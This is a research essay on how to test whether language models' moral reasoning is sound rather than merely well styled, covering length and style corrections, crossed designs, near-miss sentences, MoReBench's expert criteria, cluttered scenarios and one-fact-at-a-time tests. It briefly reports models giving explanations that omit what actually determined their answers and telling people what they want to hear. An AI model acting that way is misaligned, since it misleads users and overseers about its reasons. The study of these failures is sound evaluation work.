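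Length is hard to control for when one author always writes more. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a model's answers are consistently longer than the baseline's, researchers cannot accurately estimate how good they would be at the same length. A study can avoid this by asking each author for both short and long answers.

Corrections of this kind have since become common in public rankings of chatbots. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, introduced one in August 2024 for length, headings, bold type and lists. GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that also corrected for emoji and emotional tone. The weight for length was 0.24, about eight times the weight for headings. Scale AI's *SEAL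 Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also corrects for how long each answer takes to load.

None of these lists includes moral vocabulary. A researcher could add a count of words like "dignity" and "autonomy", but this would increase the risk of over-correction, because an author who reasons about autonomy needs the word. If a model's arguments kept their lead after correction, we could conclude that the lead didn't come from the features in the formula, but it could still come from the model's vocabulary or verdicts.

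### Writing each argument in two styles

A crossed design avoids these statistical problems by putting sound and unsound reasoning into both plain and elevated prose. For example, four arguments might all conclude that a doctor should tell a patient how ill she is:

- **Sound, plain:** She can't plan the time she has left if she doesn't know how long it is.
- **Sound, elevated:** Only a patient apprised of her prognosis can determine the course of her remaining life.
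- **Unsound, plain:** The doctor told another patient last week, and he took it well.
- **Unsound, elevated:** The equanimity of a previous patient attests to the propriety of disclosure.

Because all four support the same verdict, a rater's opinion about what the doctor should do can't explain why she prefers one to another. Each rater should see only one version of an argument, so she doesn't notice the rewriting. Suppose the average ratings out of 10, over many such sets, were as follows.

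| Reasoning | Plain prose | Elevated prose | Effect of elevated prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Unsound | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Effect of sound reasoning | +3 | +2 | |

In this invented example, sound reasoning raises ratings by 3 points in plain prose and 2 points in elevated prose, for an average effect of 2.5 points. Elevated prose raises ratings by 1 point for sound arguments and 2 points for unsound ones, for an average effect of 1.5 points. The interaction is 2 − 3 = −1, which means that elevated prose narrows the gap between raters' scores for sound and unsound arguments by one point, as it would if it made flaws harder to see.

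An ordinary comparison of two authors could give very different results with the same raters, depending on the authors' styles. If one author wrote sound arguments in elevated prose and the other wrote unsound arguments in plain prose, the first would lead by 4 points. If they exchanged styles, the lead would shrink to 1 point, and neither number would measure the effect of reasoning alone.

The same method can test whether style explains a model's lead over people. In *Discerning What Matters*, Daniel Kilov and colleagues say they didn't control for stylistic differences between people's and models' answers, and suggest having models rephrase human answers or the reverse. Doing both would be best, because if readers preferred GPT-4's reasons to a student's whether both were in GPT-4's prose or both in the student's, the prose could not explain the preference. Garcia and colleagues did only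 half of this, rewriting the model's answers to make them more human but leaving the human answers unchanged.

Rewriting an argument in a different style can easily change the argument itself. The elevated version of the first argument says that *only* an informed patient can determine the course of her life, which is slightly stronger than the claim in the plain version. Before collecting ratings, researchers should ask a separate group to list the reasons in each version and say how strong a claim it makes, then discard pairs that don't match. They also need several people with relevant training to agree on which arguments are sound.

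A model judge would pass this test if the quality of the reasoning had a large effect on its ratings and style had almost none. Passing would show that it can detect the kinds of flaw used in the materials, even in good prose, though it might still miss subtler ones.

### Nonsense and near misses

A researcher could give language models and model judges meaningless items like the DIT's, but a sentence about the epitome of eating is too easy to reject. A near miss is harder because it keeps the vocabulary and rhythm of a good argument but destroys its logic:

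- Authority is legitimate only while the people under it can withdraw their consent.
- Consent is legitimate only while the people under it can withdraw their authority.

In each pair, one sentence makes sense and the other arranges the same words into nonsense, so counts of words, syllables or moral terms cannot distinguish them. A judge that assigns both sentences to Stage 5 is responding to vocabulary. A judge that guessed which sentence made sense would get at least 15 of 20 pairs right only about 2 per cent of the time.

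A language model might choose the better of two sentences only because that sentence more closely resembles its training text. To rule this out, researchers can keep the sentence the same and change the story. "The tenants had no say in this" is a strong objection when a landlord turns a courtyard into a car park without asking anyone, but it is false when the tenants voted for the car park. If a model rates the sentence highly in the first story and low in the second, style can't explain the difference, because the wording is the same in both.

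Passing would show that the model connects an argument to the facts of a case, which is a modest achievement but more than a P score establishes. The test should also include less obvious mismatches, since a model could spot this one just by noticing that the sentence contradicts the story.

### Asking models to use an argument

Rest dropped his comprehension task because people found it so demanding. Language models don't get tired, so researchers could easily ask a model what each of its four top-ranked DIT items means and have a human scorer or a model judge check the answers.

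Paraphrase alone is a weaker test for a model than for a person, because a model may be able to replace "consent" with "agreement" and "withdraw" with "take back" without understanding the reasoning. Researchers can make the task harder by offering several restatements, including one that reuses the original words but changes the meaning and another that keeps the meaning but shares none of the words. The model then has to choose the correct restatement even though another is worded more like the original.

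Spotting a flaw in an argument requires more than a good style. In one possible item, a patient has told her doctor that she doesn't want to hear her prognosis, and the argument is that he should tell her because patients who ask for the truth have a right to it. The model has to notice that she didn't ask. Researchers must mix flawed arguments with sound ones, because otherwise a model that objects to every argument would get a perfect score. With 20 of each, that model would correctly flag the 20 flawed arguments but also wrongly flag the 20 sound ones.

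The most informative probe is to have respondents apply a principle to a new case, preferably one where the principle leads to a verdict they wouldn't otherwise choose. Suppose the principle is that a rule binds only people who had a fair chance to influence it, and a chess club votes to ban phones. One member skipped the vote to go to the cinema, and another never received the notice. The principle implies that the rule binds the first member and not the second, even though both were absent. A respondent who only associates the principle with sympathy for people who didn't vote will excuse both.

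Such probes also separate understanding from preference, because someone can reject the principle and still say correctly what it implies. A model that passed on many unfamiliar cases would show that it can use the principle when asked, but not that the principle affects its advice when nobody mentions it.

### Scoring answers against experts' criteria

Another approach is to have experts decide in advance what a good answer should contain, then check each point separately. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy to write 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. In some scenarios, a person asks for advice, such as whether to force themselves to eat a friend's unappealing meal. In others, an AI has to act, such as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

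Every scenario has at least 20 criteria, with weights from −3 for something very harmful to +3 for something essential. A model judge decides whether the answer meets each one. The answer earns a criterion's weight, ignoring its sign, by meeting a positive criterion or avoiding a negative one, and the score is the share of the total weight earned. Suppose the weights are 3, 2, 1 and −2. An answer that meets the first two, misses the third and avoids the fourth gets 7 of 8 points, or 87.5 per cent.

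This helps against the style confound because a graceful sentence gets no credit unless it makes one of the required points. But longer answers have more chances to make those points, so Chiu and colleagues also report a corrected score, which is a model's average score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average length of its answers in characters. A model that scores 60 with 1,500 characters falls to 40, and one that scores 45 with 900 characters rises to 50. This correction is much cruder than the regression because it assumes that an answer twice as long should score twice as high.

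Their validation is more convincing. Six experts each wrote low-, medium- and high-quality arguments for the same conclusion in a set of 30 cases, at about 500 words each. The scores differed significantly between the three levels, and length is unlikely to explain this because the arguments were similarly long. Style could have contributed, since an expert who sets out to argue badly may also write badly. Five other experts wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusion. These averaged 0.55 against 0.53 for the first group, which was not a significant difference (*p* = .56). The criteria therefore don't seem to favour one side strongly, although with only 30 cases there could still be a bias of up to about nine points in one direction.

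The experts' scores also provide a rough version of the human standard that Zhu and Lazar said was missing. Experts who were trying to write well scored 0.53 to 0.55, while the 13 models that Zhu and Lazar rescored got 63 to 75 out of 100. If the two scales are the same, every model scored higher than the experts. The comparison isn't fair, because the experts covered only 30 cases and had about 500 words, but it suggests that missing a third of the criteria doesn't necessarily indicate poor moral reasoning.

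Most of the original results concern the models' thinking traces, the text a reasoning model writes as it works on a problem before answering. The table shows the average share of criteria that 14 models satisfied.

| What the criteria assess | Average satisfied |
|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Reasoning clearly and systematically | 53.6% |
| Explaining how considerations weigh against each other | 47.9% |
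| Helping the person choose what to do | 50.1% |
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% |

Chiu and colleagues conclude that models are good at avoiding harm and poor at weighing considerations. The first result may be easier to achieve than it looks, since any answer that leaves out the harmful advice, including a blank one, satisfies a negative criterion.

The comparison between models is also doubtful, because several companies reveal only summaries of their models' thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces satisfied 26.9 per cent of the criteria for weighing considerations, among the lowest results. But when Zhu and Lazar scored its final answers on all the criteria, it came first of 13 models. The low score therefore probably reflects how little of its reasoning appeared in the traces.

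Zhu and Lazar also compared 5,181 pairs of criteria in which a model and an expert had made the same or nearly the same point. When a judge applied both criteria to the same answer, the answer met the model's 89.4 per cent of the time and the expert's 81.4 per cent. Experts often added a further demand, for instance that the answer should acknowledge something "honestly", and a single adverb like this can make one model look worse than another.

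A second set of 150 scenarios comes closer to testing comprehension, because models must reason within one of five moral theories, whether or not they would choose it themselves. The models did best on Kant's ethics of duty (65.9 per cent) and Bentham's utilitarianism (64.8), and worst on David Gauthier's contractarianism (56.7). They may understand the first two theories better, or their training data may include more about them.

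A high score on expert criteria shows that an answer contains the points experts look for, but not that those points led to the model's recommendation. A model could list the considerations and then recommend what it would have recommended without them.

### Finding what matters in a cluttered story

Test scenarios usually make it obvious what is morally important. The famine story in the DIT, for example, contains little besides theft, hunger and hoarding. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that most evaluations check whether models agree with human judgments about carefully prepared cases like this.

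Kilov and colleagues tested how much this preparation helps. In their first experiment, six models and some members of the public analysed 12 scenarios from published research. They had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would like to know. The researchers picked the best human answer for each scenario, and 590 people then compared pairs of answers.

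The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded language. Another 586 people compared the answers, which now included some by professional philosophers. The table shows how often we would expect raters to say that a model identified the relevant features better than the member of the public did, calculated from the coefficients Kilov and colleagues report.

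| Model | Published scenarios | New, cluttered scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

No model did significantly worse than people on any question in the first experiment, but three did on this question in the second. Style is a poor explanation for the reversal. If raters had preferred the models' answers in the first experiment just because they sounded better, the same models should have kept that advantage in the second, unless their style changed with the scenarios.

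The second experiment differed from the first in more than its irrelevant details. Its scenarios were new, so they couldn't have been in the models' training data. Its writers and raters were also different, and most of the raters lived in Britain rather than North America. To isolate the effect of the irrelevant details, researchers would have to test the same new scenarios with and without them.

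The philosophers didn't do significantly better than the public on any question. Kilov and colleagues take this to mean that ordinary people reasoned about as well as professionals. It could also mean that lay raters can't recognise better moral analysis, which would make their ratings of the models less informative too. Having philosophers rate the same answers without knowing who wrote them would help decide between these explanations.

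A model that did well on cluttered scenarios would have shown that it can find the morally important facts without wording that points to them. This skill is closer to what an adviser needs, because people who ask for advice rarely know which parts of their story matter. The models in this experiment are now old, and newer ones may do much better.

### Changing one fact at a time

If a model bases a verdict on the reason it gives, changing the fact behind that reason should affect the verdict. Suppose a model says that a nurse shouldn't look at a colleague's medical record because the colleague hasn't agreed. In a second version, he has asked her to look. In a third, he still hasn't agreed, but the events take place on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. The verdict should change in the second version and stay the same in the third.

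Researchers need to test changes to both relevant and irrelevant facts because some models' verdicts are unstable. If a model changes its verdict in 70 of 100 cases when the relevant fact changes and in 10 when an irrelevant one does, the 60-point difference is good evidence that the stated reasons matter. A model that changes its verdict in 70 cases under both conditions responds to the relevant fact as often as the first model does, but it responds to irrelevant facts just as often.

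Existing research suggests that morally irrelevant changes to a case can have large effects on models' moral judgments. Zhu and Lazar cite 2026 work by Shaw and others in which incidental emotional context shifted judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity. Kilov and colleagues cite an older study in which Albrecht and others reversed models' ethical verdicts by rewording cases without changing their moral content.

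Comparing reasons with choices in unchanged stories is a much weaker test. Kasat and colleagues found a fairly strong association between the stage of models' reasons and their choices (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But a model might choose first and then produce a reason that fits, which would create the same association. Kasat and colleagues cite research by Turpin and others showing that a model's explanation can leave out what determined its answer.

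Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities propose tests of this kind in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). According to UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of co-author Joshua May's university, they distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, but it is competent only if it bases them on morally relevant considerations.

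One proposed design uses test questions with parts that researchers can swap, some morally relevant and others not. For instance, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but keeping a surprise party secret from them usually isn't, and the day of the week makes no difference. The nurse example uses this design, which, like the cluttered scenarios, also tests whether models can tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

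Haas and colleagues also ask for new questions designed so that a model can't do well just by predicting what people want to hear. Near misses serve the same purpose. They want researchers to repeat each scenario with different wording and in different formats, because models have given opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. Finally, they suggest that different cultures may need different tests. This affects the whole design, because researchers must decide which facts are relevant before they can mark a change of verdict as right or wrong.

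A verdict doesn't always have to change when a fact does, even if everyone agrees that the fact is relevant. The nurse's hospital might forbid staff to open colleagues' records even with permission, so a model could give the same verdict for a different reason without contradicting itself. Researchers can allow for this by first asking the model which facts would change its verdict, then testing whether they do. They should also express the new fact in ordinary words, such as "he asked her to look it up", so that the model can't rely on a familiar term like "consent".

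If a model correctly predicted changes in its own verdicts across many new cases, and irrelevant details did not affect those verdicts, that would be strong evidence against moral ventriloquism. Researchers could then use the model's reasons to predict its choices when the facts are different.
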